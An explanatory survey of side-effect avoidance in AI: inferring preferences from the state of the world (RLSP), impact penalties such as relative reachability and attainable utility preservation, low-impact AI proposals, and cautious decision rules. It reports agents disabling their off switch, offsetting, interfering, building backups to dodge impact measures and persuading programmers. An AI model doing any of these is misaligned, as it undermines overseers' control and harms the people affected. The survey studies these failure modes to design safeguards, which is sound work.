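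Suppose Alice has crossed the room twice, each time going either through the vase or around it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she goes either way with equal probability. If she does care, she goes around it 99% of the time. The vase is intact only if she went around it both times, which has a probability of 0.25 if she doesn't care and 0.98 if she does. A robot that started at even odds and sees the vase intact now gives a 20% chance that she doesn't care. If the vase were still intact after ten crossings, the robot would give about 0.1%. Walking on a carpet, however, leaves no trace, so the robot can't learn from the carpet's condition what Alice thinks of carpets.

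### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

The algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past or RLSP, searches for the θ that best explains the state the robot sees:

1. Start with a guess at θ and work out how a person with those values would act.
2. Use the known rules of the environment to calculate how probable each past is, given θ and the present state.
3. For each past, compare its features with those such a person would produce on average from the same starting point. This gives the change in θ that would make the past more likely.
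4. Average these changes, giving more weight to the more probable pasts, then adjust θ and repeat.

Dynamic programming makes this feasible in a small world by reusing results for short sequences when calculating longer ones. A prior over the weights θ keeps them from growing too large. The robot then adds the inferred reward function to the one it was given, and a number λ sets the balance between them.

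RLSP accounts for uncertainty about the past but produces a single best estimate of θ, which the robot then treats as true. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that keeps a whole distribution over θ, which would let a robot plan cautiously or ask about features whose value is uncertain. This version was slower and noisier, and in their experiments they used only the distribution's average.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) with three other robots. One followed the written reward alone. Another was penalised for any change in the features of the starting state. The third used relative reachability, which penalises actions that make states harder to reach than they would be if the robot did nothing.

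| Environment | Written reward only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
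| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first environment, the written reward mentions only a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path to it. RLSP inferred that Alice dislikes broken vases. Because the likely routes to her own door crossed carpets, it also wrongly inferred that she slightly likes standing on them.

The second environment adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for changed features broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP put no weight on the train's location, because no preference about it would help explain the final state.

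The apple and battery tests involve changes that Alice wants. In the apple test, the written reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has to infer what Alice wants from a basket that started empty and now contains two apples. Only RLSP led it to pick more. In the battery test, the train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. One of the two batteries is gone, and the train is still running. From this, RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train to run, and its robot delivered the other battery even in the hard version, where the written reward covers only the door. Both penalties count using a battery as a disturbance, so their robots succeeded in the easy version, where the written reward includes the train, only if the penalty was small.

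In the last environment, the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but it is in the robot's way. Alice would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and its robot walked over the vase. The robots using either of the two penalties left the vase intact, because neither penalty depends on how the vase came to be there.

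This failure occurred when the robot knew where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with a robot that assumed she could have started anywhere. It considered pasts in which she had started at the purple door, where the quickest route to her goal would have broken the vase. The intact vase was therefore evidence that she cared about it, so the robot went around it. The robot behaved better with less knowledge, but its correct inference depended on journeys that Alice never made.

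RLSP also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if the assumed time is too short. If the time is too long, it still learns what to leave alone, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that someone has been careful. But it underestimates how much Alice wants apples, since collecting only two in 100 steps would suggest that she doesn't want them much.

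Shah and colleagues built these small worlds to illustrate the strengths and limits of their method, so the pattern of results in the table matters more than the number of successes. The penalties fail when people want a change, and RLSP fails when nobody had occasion to cause the damage. Because RLSP's prior is centred on a weight of zero, the robot is free to alter anything the room gives no evidence about, which is the reverse of Russell's principle.

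Where the room does give evidence, RLSP can have the opposite problem, which Shah calls a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The inferred reward strongly favours the present state, because the method assumes that Alice has already made that state good. But she presumably bought a robot to change something. Adding the two reward functions settles this conflict only roughly. Shah proposes using the inferred reward as a prior in an assistance game, where the robot revises that prior as it learns more from her.

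### From small grids to learned models

Adding up all the possible pasts is practical only in a tiny world with known rules. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a sample of them instead. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, starts from the present state and simulates backwards. One neural network predicts which action came just before, and another predicts the state in which the person took it. A third learns features by compressing states into a short list of numbers.

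The algorithm simulates a few steps back in time, then forwards again from the point it reached, with a simulated person who has the currently inferred values. It compares the features along the two paths. If those values include wanting the vase broken, the vase is intact on the backward path, but the simulated Alice breaks it on the forward path, so the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases. It starts with one-step paths and gradually lengthens them.

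The network has to learn its features separately because one state contains too little information to learn both the features and their weights. An algorithm that also learned the features from that state could assign a reward of 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other, which would fit the evidence perfectly but give the robot no useful information.

Lindner and colleagues first gave Deep RLSP the hand-coded features of the earlier grid worlds, and it succeeded wherever the original algorithm had. They then tested it on simulated bodies in motion. Deep RLSP learned to run forwards from ten snapshots of a running "cheetah", scoring 6,917 on average, compared with 13,236 for a system trained on the true reward. It also learned to balance the cheetah on one leg fairly well from a single snapshot, although the cheetah sometimes fell on its back.

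Simulating the past was not always necessary. A much simpler method, which rewards the system for resembling the average snapshot, scored 12,829 at running backwards, against 7,917 for Deep RLSP. But at balancing a pendulum, the simple method scored 3 and Deep RLSP scored 335, out of a possible 1,000. These tests measured how well a system copied a skill, so they don't show that a robot with learned features would avoid breaking a vase. Lindner and colleagues also found it hard to train the networks that simulate the past.

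More recent work applies the idea to more realistic rooms, but doesn't reconstruct how a room came to look as it does. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes a tidying system called APOLLO, which learns one person's habits in one room from earlier arrangements of that room. For each object, APOLLO uses those habits and whatever is already in place to choose a surface or leave the object unplaced. A small model makes the easy decisions and passes doubtful ones to a language model.

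APOLLO doesn't assume that everything it sees is where the person wants it. Some test rooms contain deliberate mistakes, which earlier tidying methods generally did not allow for. The test set also includes unusual but consistent preferences, such as wanting as many things as possible on display. Collin and Ayub report that APOLLO gets better results than earlier methods based on language models, while using the language model much less. However, a language model generated all 30 users and their 900 arrangements, and Collin and Ayub warn against treating these as real human preferences.

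A robot could also observe traces of the past more directly. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) reconstructs recent human actions from the heat and ultraviolet traces they leave on objects. A robot that could tell who had touched the vase, and roughly how, would have fewer possible pasts to consider, but it would still have to work out why the person touched it.

### States that nobody chose

All these methods depend on a model of what people could have done. Without one, a robot can't tell which parts of a room result from somebody's choices. If it doesn't know that milk goes off, it may conclude from a carton of sour milk that the household prefers it that way. This is probably the least worrying limitation for a capable system, since it can learn such facts without inferring anyone's values. Choosing the features is harder. RLSP can infer that Alice cares about the number of broken vases only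 if somebody, or some other learning method, has supplied that number as a feature.

The argument also assumes that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The mess shows that Bob ranks cleaning below his other work, but not how clean he would like the room to be if a robot cleaned it. People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who improves with experience, so that an observer need not treat early mistakes as preferences.

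Poverty is a more serious case. A family may live in a cold flat with an empty fridge because they can't afford anything else. If the robot's model leaves out their income, it will compare the flat with warmer ones they could never have rented and infer that they don't mind the cold. Jeon and colleagues point out that when the options are implicit, the robot may get them wrong and draw worse conclusions about the reward. This mistake would most hurt people with the fewest options, because their surroundings differ most from what they would choose if they could.

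Lindner and colleagues note that their method assumes a single person shaped the world, when in fact people's actions limit one another's. A polluted river may suit the factory that discharges into it but harm the town downstream. A robot that assumed one person had arranged the whole valley would conclude that this person wanted the factory's products and didn't much mind the pollution.

Even for a single person, the method has trouble distinguishing a goal from its by-products. In the battery test, RLSP inferred both that Alice liked a running train and that she disliked batteries, because each preference explained the missing battery about equally well. The same reasoning could lead to the conclusion that people like carbon dioxide, since they have kept adding it to the air while burning fuel for other purposes.

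Oxygen poses the opposite problem. People need it in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that RLSP would not infer that anybody wants it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but possibly an important one for more capable systems. In general, if people could not have changed a feature, its observed state is equally probable whatever they think of it. The robot then has only its prior to rely on, with all the difficulties that involves.

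A false inference from poverty or pollution is more dangerous than a lack of evidence about oxygen. A robot still has a reason to ask about a feature when it knows it has no evidence, but once it has confidently misread the family's cold flat, it has almost no reason to ask because it expects the answer to make no difference.

A designer can limit the damage by letting the robot draw conclusions only about things that people could easily have changed and had some reason to change, such as the furniture. For everything else, the robot needs a default that doesn't depend on how the world came to be the way it is. The two penalties in the grid worlds were defaults of this kind, and they protected the distant vase without any theory of what Alice wanted.

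## Measuring how much an action disturbs the world

An impact penalty takes points from a robot for any change that moves the world away from a reference state. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as an AI that achieves something while doing as little in the world as possible.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's score for each step as

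task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state that the robot's action leads to, and s′ is the baseline state that the robot compares with s. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and the penalty weight β sets how much that deviation matters relative to the task.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot banned from making irreversible changes could never make an omelette, because it cannot unbreak the eggs. With a well-chosen penalty, the robot would break the eggs, since the omelette is worth a lot, but walk around a vase, since breaking it would save only a few steps. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), the baseline, the measure of deviation from it and the weight of the penalty are all difficult to choose in practice.

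### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the robot starts work, which is adequate if only the robot changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a miniature sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. The robot has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt. Once the diner eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so robots penalized relative to this baseline tended to take the sushi off the belt. Robots with no penalty usually left it alone, which means the penalty caused the side effect in this case.

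Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 forum post, uses the word "clingy" for a system that stops other people's changes as well as its own. (TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, who later developed one of the main impact measures.)

The designer can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the world where the robot never acted, so the robot keeps losing points for as long as the vase is whole. In the experiments, some robots took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back so that it broke.

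Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more alarming version, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death rate where it would have been without the cure.

A third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the robot had acted as it did until its latest step and then done nothing. Once the robot has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the robot has no penalty to avoid by putting it back.

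However, this baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the vase would break even if the robot did nothing, so the robot receives no penalty. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen if the robot did nothing from its present state onwards, simulate the same from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. Researchers call these simulations inaction rollouts. The vase breaks only in the first, so the robot is penalized for dropping it.

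*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that rollouts still miss some delayed harm. In its example, a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A robot using rollouts is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty and the robot has no incentive to close the door.

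They therefore recommend going back to a comparison with the world in which the robot never acted, where the door stays shut and the vase intact. This makes the robot close the door, but it also allows bad offsetting again. They suggest using the task reward to tell good offsetting from bad. If the robot gets a reward at every step when the vase is off the belt, and not just once for removing it, it loses that reward by putting the vase back. This seems reasonable, since the designer has to describe the task anyway. But the designer then has to work out which effects are part of the task and reward all of them.

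"Doing nothing" is also harder to define outside a gridworld. On a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill the passengers' coffee. A driving system with the stepwise baseline would therefore receive no penalty for spilling the coffee by driving badly. Following the road would be a better default, but it suits only driving, and the designer would need another default for each new kind of task.

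### Counting lost options

An obvious way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the robot is already there and 0 if it can never get there, and it can also shrink with the number of steps the journey takes. The unreachability measure is then

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Any irreversible act brings the measure to its maximum of 1, so further damage adds no penalty. Breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one, and a robot that has broken an egg for an omelette could then set fire to the kitchen without increasing its penalty.

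Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to solve this, counts everything that the robot can no longer reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is how much less reachable x is compared with the baseline, or zero if x is more reachable.

Suppose a robot can break vases but not mend them. Its world contains two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four possible states. At the baseline both vases are whole, so the robot can reach all four states. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two. It has lost 2/4 of the states, so the measure is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and the measure is 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in either case.

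In one experiment, a box blocks the robot's path. Pushing it down into a corner gives the shortest route, but nobody can get the box out again. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. Neither push is fully reversible, because the robot ends up on the other side of the box. The robots using the unreachability measure pushed the box into the corner with all three baselines, while those using relative reachability pushed it to the right.

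### Attainable utility preservation

People care about more than which states a robot can reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the robot's ability to pursue other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could expect to score on Rᵢ if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing,

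PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task and λ is the penalty weight.

Suppose a household robot has two auxiliary goals, dusting the shelves and arranging flowers in the vase. If it does nothing now, it could score 10 on the first and 8 on the second. If it pushes through the door and breaks the vase, it could still score 10 for dusting but only 2 for flowers, because the flowers would have to go in a jug. The penalty is |10 − 10| + |2 − 8| = 6 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18, so the scaled penalty is 6/18, or one third.

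If pushing through the door earns a task reward of 1, the AUP reward is 1 − λ/3, while doing nothing earns 0 and has no penalty. The robot goes through the door when λ is 2 and stays put when λ exceeds 3. Dividing by the scale makes the units irrelevant. If the designer had multiplied every auxiliary score by ten, the fraction would be 60/180, which is still 1/3.

The straight bars in the penalty denote absolute value, so an improvement is penalized as much as a loss of the same size. If some action raised the flower score from 8 to 14, the scaled penalty would again be 6/18. Turner and colleagues chose this because of the off switch. A robot about to be switched off can score nothing on any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch would improve its prospects on all of them. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize this. A drawback of the AUP rule is that it also penalizes some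 changes that people would welcome.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Spilt paint interferes with almost any goal that involves a clean floor, as a broken vase does with every goal that involves the vase. Turner and colleagues therefore expected that if a robot stayed able to pursue many arbitrary goals, it would probably stay able to pursue the right one. Their experiments used randomly generated reward functions as the auxiliary goals.

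Seven robots were tested in five grid worlds, each with a different behavior to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the off-switch world, a robot succeeds by letting itself be switched off before it reaches its goal.

| Robot | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
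|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| AUP, counting losses only | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
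| AUP, no simulation of later steps | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| AUP, full version | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The full version used the stepwise baseline with rollouts. Without rollouts, the penalty compares outcomes only one step ahead, so it barely reflects how much the robot gains by disabling its off switch. For example, suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on. At the discount rate in these experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when the comparison looks one step ahead, but 250 when the comparison is with being switched off.

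The comparison doesn't show that AUP is a better measure than relative reachability. The relative reachability robot used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses, and AUP robots with either of those features also failed tests. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's usual baseline and also counted gains.

Krakovna and colleagues found mostly the same results. In their sushi, belt and box worlds, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with the stepwise baseline. Relative reachability also did well with the never-acted baseline if it counted only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so creates no penalty to offset. The two teams got different results on the off switch. With the starting-state baseline, the robot in the AUP experiments disabled the switch, but none of Krakovna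 and colleagues' robots did, perhaps because disabling it was irreversible.

The most surprising result is probably that as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects. In a small grid, a robot that blocks its own path makes nearly every goal harder to pursue. If the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another, Turner and colleagues would have needed an enormous number of goals to find one that discouraged side effects. It is less clear how often scratching a table in a real house would affect a robot's ability to pursue random goals.

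### Future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the robot to do something else afterwards. If the robot breaks the vase today, it cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. Instead of a penalty, the robot gets a bonus for remaining able to do an unknown second task:

bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × E[γ^N(s, i)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, and in the experiments it was the same for every state. N(s, i) is the number of steps the robot would need to get from s to i. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so distant goals are worth less. D(s) is the chance that the present task ends in s. It is 1 if s is a final state and 1 − γ otherwise.

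A robot with this bonus interferes again, because some possible future tasks involve the sushi and the diner is about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second robot that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and is now in state s′. The robot gets credit for a future task only when both robots have completed it, so the last part of the formula becomes

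E[γ^max(N(s, i), N(s′, i))]

If the robot is three steps from a goal and its imaginary counterpart is five steps away, the robot gets credit as if it were five steps away, so it gains nothing by being closer. If the robot is eight steps away instead, it gets credit for being eight steps away, which is less. If the counterpart can never reach the goal, the robot gets no credit for that task, no matter what it does. Tasks that need the sushi therefore stop counting once the diner would have eaten it anyway.

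This version allows an exact definition of interference. The robot has an incentive to interfere if some behaviour scores higher than the baseline policy when the reward for the present task is removed and only the bonus is left. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world no behaviour scores higher than the baseline policy, and that the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

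Random events make it harder to measure how much an action disturbs the world. Suppose somebody walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The robot should not interfere with that person on those occasions, and it should not break the vase on the other nine. It therefore has to compare the effects of its actions with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average. A simulator can replay the same random events to make this comparison, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

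They tested the bonus in the sushi and box worlds, in a world with a vase on the shortest path, and in two puzzles where boxes are in the way of a robot collecting coins. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-coin puzzle | Three-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
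| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large |
| Neural approximation, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural approximation with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin makes it disappear, so a robot rewarded for being able to return the world to its starting state loses that bonus as soon as it collects one. After that, it has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task robot still has a reason, because some possible tasks involve moving them.

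The exact method ran out of memory on the larger puzzle, which is still tiny compared with a kitchen. The neural network can handle that puzzle but causes about one side effect per run.

### Beyond small grids

Relative reachability has a similar problem of scale because its exact form compares every pair of states. TurnTrout adds that it could not work literally in the real world, even with unlimited computing power, because entropy may prevent anyone from ever restoring exactly the same state. The robot therefore needs a coarser description of states, in which a room with an intact vase counts as the same room even after the air has moved.

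AUP needs only the scores for its auxiliary goals, so it should scale better. Turner later used it in SafeLife, a more complex simulated world. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which collects this work, he claims that AUP reduces an agent's impact, but not that it reliably stops an agent from seeking power.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures are limited to relatively simple environments, because they require the system to observe the state of the world, and an advanced agent works in places it can never fully observe. This conclusion may be too strict, since *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines a version of AUP that averages over the system's beliefs about the state, and gives this measure priority over the task. The measure still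 depends on the quality of those beliefs.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems, not when training them. It is hard to define "doing nothing" or an auxiliary goal for an agent that answers email.

AUP and the future-tasks method also have a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both methods protect the agent's own options. If a robot locked its owner out of the study and kept the key, it could still go in and out, and could unlock the door for the owner at any time. Its own options would hardly change, so neither method would penalize the robot much for locking the door.

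### Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a much more powerful system in mind, one that might take over the world's resources in order to make paperclips. They give it the utility function

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures impact and μ is the penalty weight. They put an upper limit on u so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by doing the task enormously well. R has no limit.

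One proposed baseline is a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To make this a real possibility, the start signal would travel through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The AI can then compare the probable future given that the signal arrived (X) with the probable future given that it did not (¬X).

They measure the gap using millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible combination of values for all these facts, then

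R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

No single fact matters much, but the hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. Another of their proposals measures how much data about the future an observer would need to tell that anyone had turned the AI on.

Chaos is a problem for any such measure, because everything the AI does will eventually alter the weather. If the measure counts that as a maximal disturbance, every action gets the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects what the AI chooses. Arbital suggests that the AI might then see no reason to avoid steering a hurricane, since all the air was going to move anyway. Worse, this problem might not show up in testing, because a less capable system would not predict such distant effects.

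Armstrong and Levinstein want to count only the effects that the AI could have predicted. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a very close election. They would not call the AI's choice of breakfast high impact, since many other trivial things could have had the same effect. A concern raised on Arbital is that this approach might allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

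### Whether an impact measure already contains values

Arbital raises a more basic objection. Every action changes something, so someone has to decide which changes count, and that requires knowing what people value. A designer who could make that decision properly would have little need for an impact penalty.

The reply in the same entry is that the system can try to disturb fewer variables without knowing which ones are important. "Have fewer side effects" may be a simple enough idea for a system to learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of bad effects can't be reduced to a simple idea. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise say that their billions of variables don't need precise definitions, because the number of variables is what constrains the AI. Experiments with random auxiliary goals in AUP also support this view.

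That evidence comes from grids whose designers had already decided what to include in the state, such as a vase but not a scratch on the floor. This choice greatly affects the penalties. If the second vase in the two-vase world were replaced with a crumb that the robot might step on, crushing the crumb would make two of the four states unreachable, just as breaking the vase would. Relative reachability would therefore penalize both equally, which is also a judgement about their value, and a bad one.

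Krakovna and colleagues suggest that human feedback could teach the system how much weight to give each state, and in the later paper they suggest the same for the list of future tasks. Either would put human values back into the measure. Impact measures would then depend on a rough idea of what matters, but they could still be useful because that is much easier to supply than a complete reward function.

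In TurnTrout's post, the designer explicitly gives the robot a list of acceptable changes and penalizes it whenever its belief about what an object is changes in a way that isn't on the list, such as from a vase to shards. In 100 random grid worlds, an ordinary learner broke over 80 vases and the robot with the list broke none, at reasonable levels of sensor noise. If the designer forgets to permit something, the robot misses an opportunity but does no damage. The method still depends on describing the world as a set of objects, and TurnTrout notes that it would let a robot wipe a hard drive with a powerful magnet, because the drive would still look like a hard drive afterwards.

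The objection is hardest to answer for the consequences of the task itself. If people ask an AI to paint every car pink, they expect drivers to notice and be astonished. The AI shouldn't try to prevent that, so the penalty has to make an exception for what follows from completing the task. But the exception would also cover tiny machines that paint the cars and then keep multiplying. The obvious difference is that people would mind the multiplying machines but not the drivers' astonishment. Arbital suggests looking for some other distinction, perhaps that most ways of painting a car lead to people noticing and few lead to runaway machines, but leaves open whether this would work. It might not, because when a nuclear plant has to close, people want as little radioactivity as possible to escape, even if most ways of closing it would release more.

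### A second system

A baseline in which the system does nothing can also miss damage that something else would have caused anyway. Suppose two robots have to clear an attic, and either would finish the work alone if the other stopped. Each compares the world with one in which it does nothing. In that world the other robot still empties the attic, so each calculates that its own impact is almost zero, even if together they throw out the family photographs.

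Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this problem, and adds that a single system might create the same situation by building a backup that would take over if it stopped. Building the backup need not count as an extra disturbance, because the two systems together would take the same steps the first would have taken alone. From the next task onwards, neither would appear to have any effect.

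One remedy is to make the system consider how the backup will affect its impact during later tasks. But a system that tries to reduce its measured impact across tasks could also control the weather so that its later actions disturb the weather less, or persuade its programmers to set easier tasks.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest designing each AI to be indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch for a particular problem and point out that repeated patching ends when nobody can think of another flaw, even though some may remain.

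### Large changes that people want

Some tasks are meant to change a great deal. TurnTrout quotes an example from Taylor and colleagues in which an AI is asked to build a house for a homeless family. The AI should not pull down the neighbours' houses for materials. It should also not try to keep the family's life as it was, even though a home might change that life more than anything else the AI does. An impact measure counts both the demolition and the change in the family's life as large effects, and doesn't distinguish the intended one. TurnTrout also worries that a cautious system could block every improvement nobody thought to permit, leaving people stuck in a future that is tolerable but worse than it need be.

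Armstrong and Levinstein offer several ways to allow a chosen effect. The simplest is to exempt the AI's message to its users from the penalty. The AI can then give useful advice without otherwise affecting the world, but nothing ensures that the advice itself is safe.

Another approach is to exempt a chosen outcome from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice would have replaced its recommendation if nobody had turned it on. A year later, people announce whether the recommended stock did best. The penalty then compares the world in which the AI's choice did best with the world in which a lucky random choice did. The AI can greatly improve the odds of success, but the world in which it succeeds should look like one that luck could have produced. This works only for results that had a reasonable chance of happening without the AI.

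"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" gives the example of using a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, which would never happen by luck. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, since saving the planet is a very large impact. The paper therefore proposes two AIs, one to calculate the horizontal coordinate and one the vertical. Each evaluates its actions only in the worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses without the second coordinate, so giving the first correctly changes almost nothing. In fact both AIs are on, both give the correct coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid.

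This puts the attic problem to good use, because each AI again ignores what the other is really doing. It works only while neither AI can find out that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein say that if the AIs were robots that could walk over and look, their behaviour would probably become undefined.

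## Setting how cautious the system should be

An impact measure quantifies how much an action disturbs the world, but the designer must still decide how much disturbance a task justifies. A robot that infers what people value will rarely become certain, so the designer must also choose how it should act on the uncertainty that remains. There are several rules for doing this, and they can lead to different actions even in a simple job.

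Suppose a household robot has to clean a study where there is a pile of old papers on the floor. It estimates an 80% chance that the papers are rubbish and a 20% chance that their owner wants them. It can throw them away, pack them into boxes (which would muddle their order), clean around them or do nothing. The table uses invented numbers.

| Action | Value if rubbish | Value if wanted | Average | Worst case | Largest regret | Score with penalty |
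|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away | 10 | −10 | 6 | −10 | 12 | −2 |
| Pack into boxes | 6 | −3 | 4.2 | −3 | 5 | −3 |
| Clean around | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that maximises expected value throws the papers away, and one that plans for the worst case cleans around them. An action's regret is how much less it achieves than the action the robot would have chosen had it known the truth. Packing the papers into boxes has a regret of 4 if they are rubbish and 5 if the owner wants them. Every other action could have a regret above 5, so a robot that minimises its largest possible regret chooses the boxes.

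A fixed penalty weight does not depend on whether anyone wants the papers. The robot scores each action by taking the value of the cleaning, from the first column of numbers, and subtracting the weight times the disturbance. Here the weight is 3, and the disturbance is 4 for throwing the papers away, 3 for boxing them and 1 for cleaning around them. Doing nothing then has the highest score.

Expected value is a good guide if the 20% is right. The robot would switch to boxes if the chance that the owner wants the papers rose above about 36%, and to cleaning around them if it rose above about 44%. But the 20% may come from a poor prior, and the rule doesn't account for that.

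Worst-case planning ignores how likely each possibility is. The robot would clean around the papers even if the chance that anyone wanted them were one in a million, so the designer has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to count. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites a 2003 study by Gaskett which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

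Minimising regret gives missed benefits the same importance as harm, which makes the robot less cautious. However, its choice can depend on an option it would never take. If the robot could not throw the papers away, the largest regret for cleaning around them would fall from 8 to 4, while the largest regret for boxing them would stay at 5, so the robot would clean around them instead of boxing them.

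The fixed penalty is hard to tune. With a weight of 2 the robot throws the papers away, and with a weight of 3 it does nothing. No weight makes it choose either option in between, because throwing the papers away gains 2.5 for each unit of disturbance and the other two gain only 2.

### Putting the task first

A designer can also rank the task above the side effects instead of adding the two together. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the robot first works out the best score it could get on its task. It then picks the least harmful plan that scores within a set amount, called the slack, of that best score.

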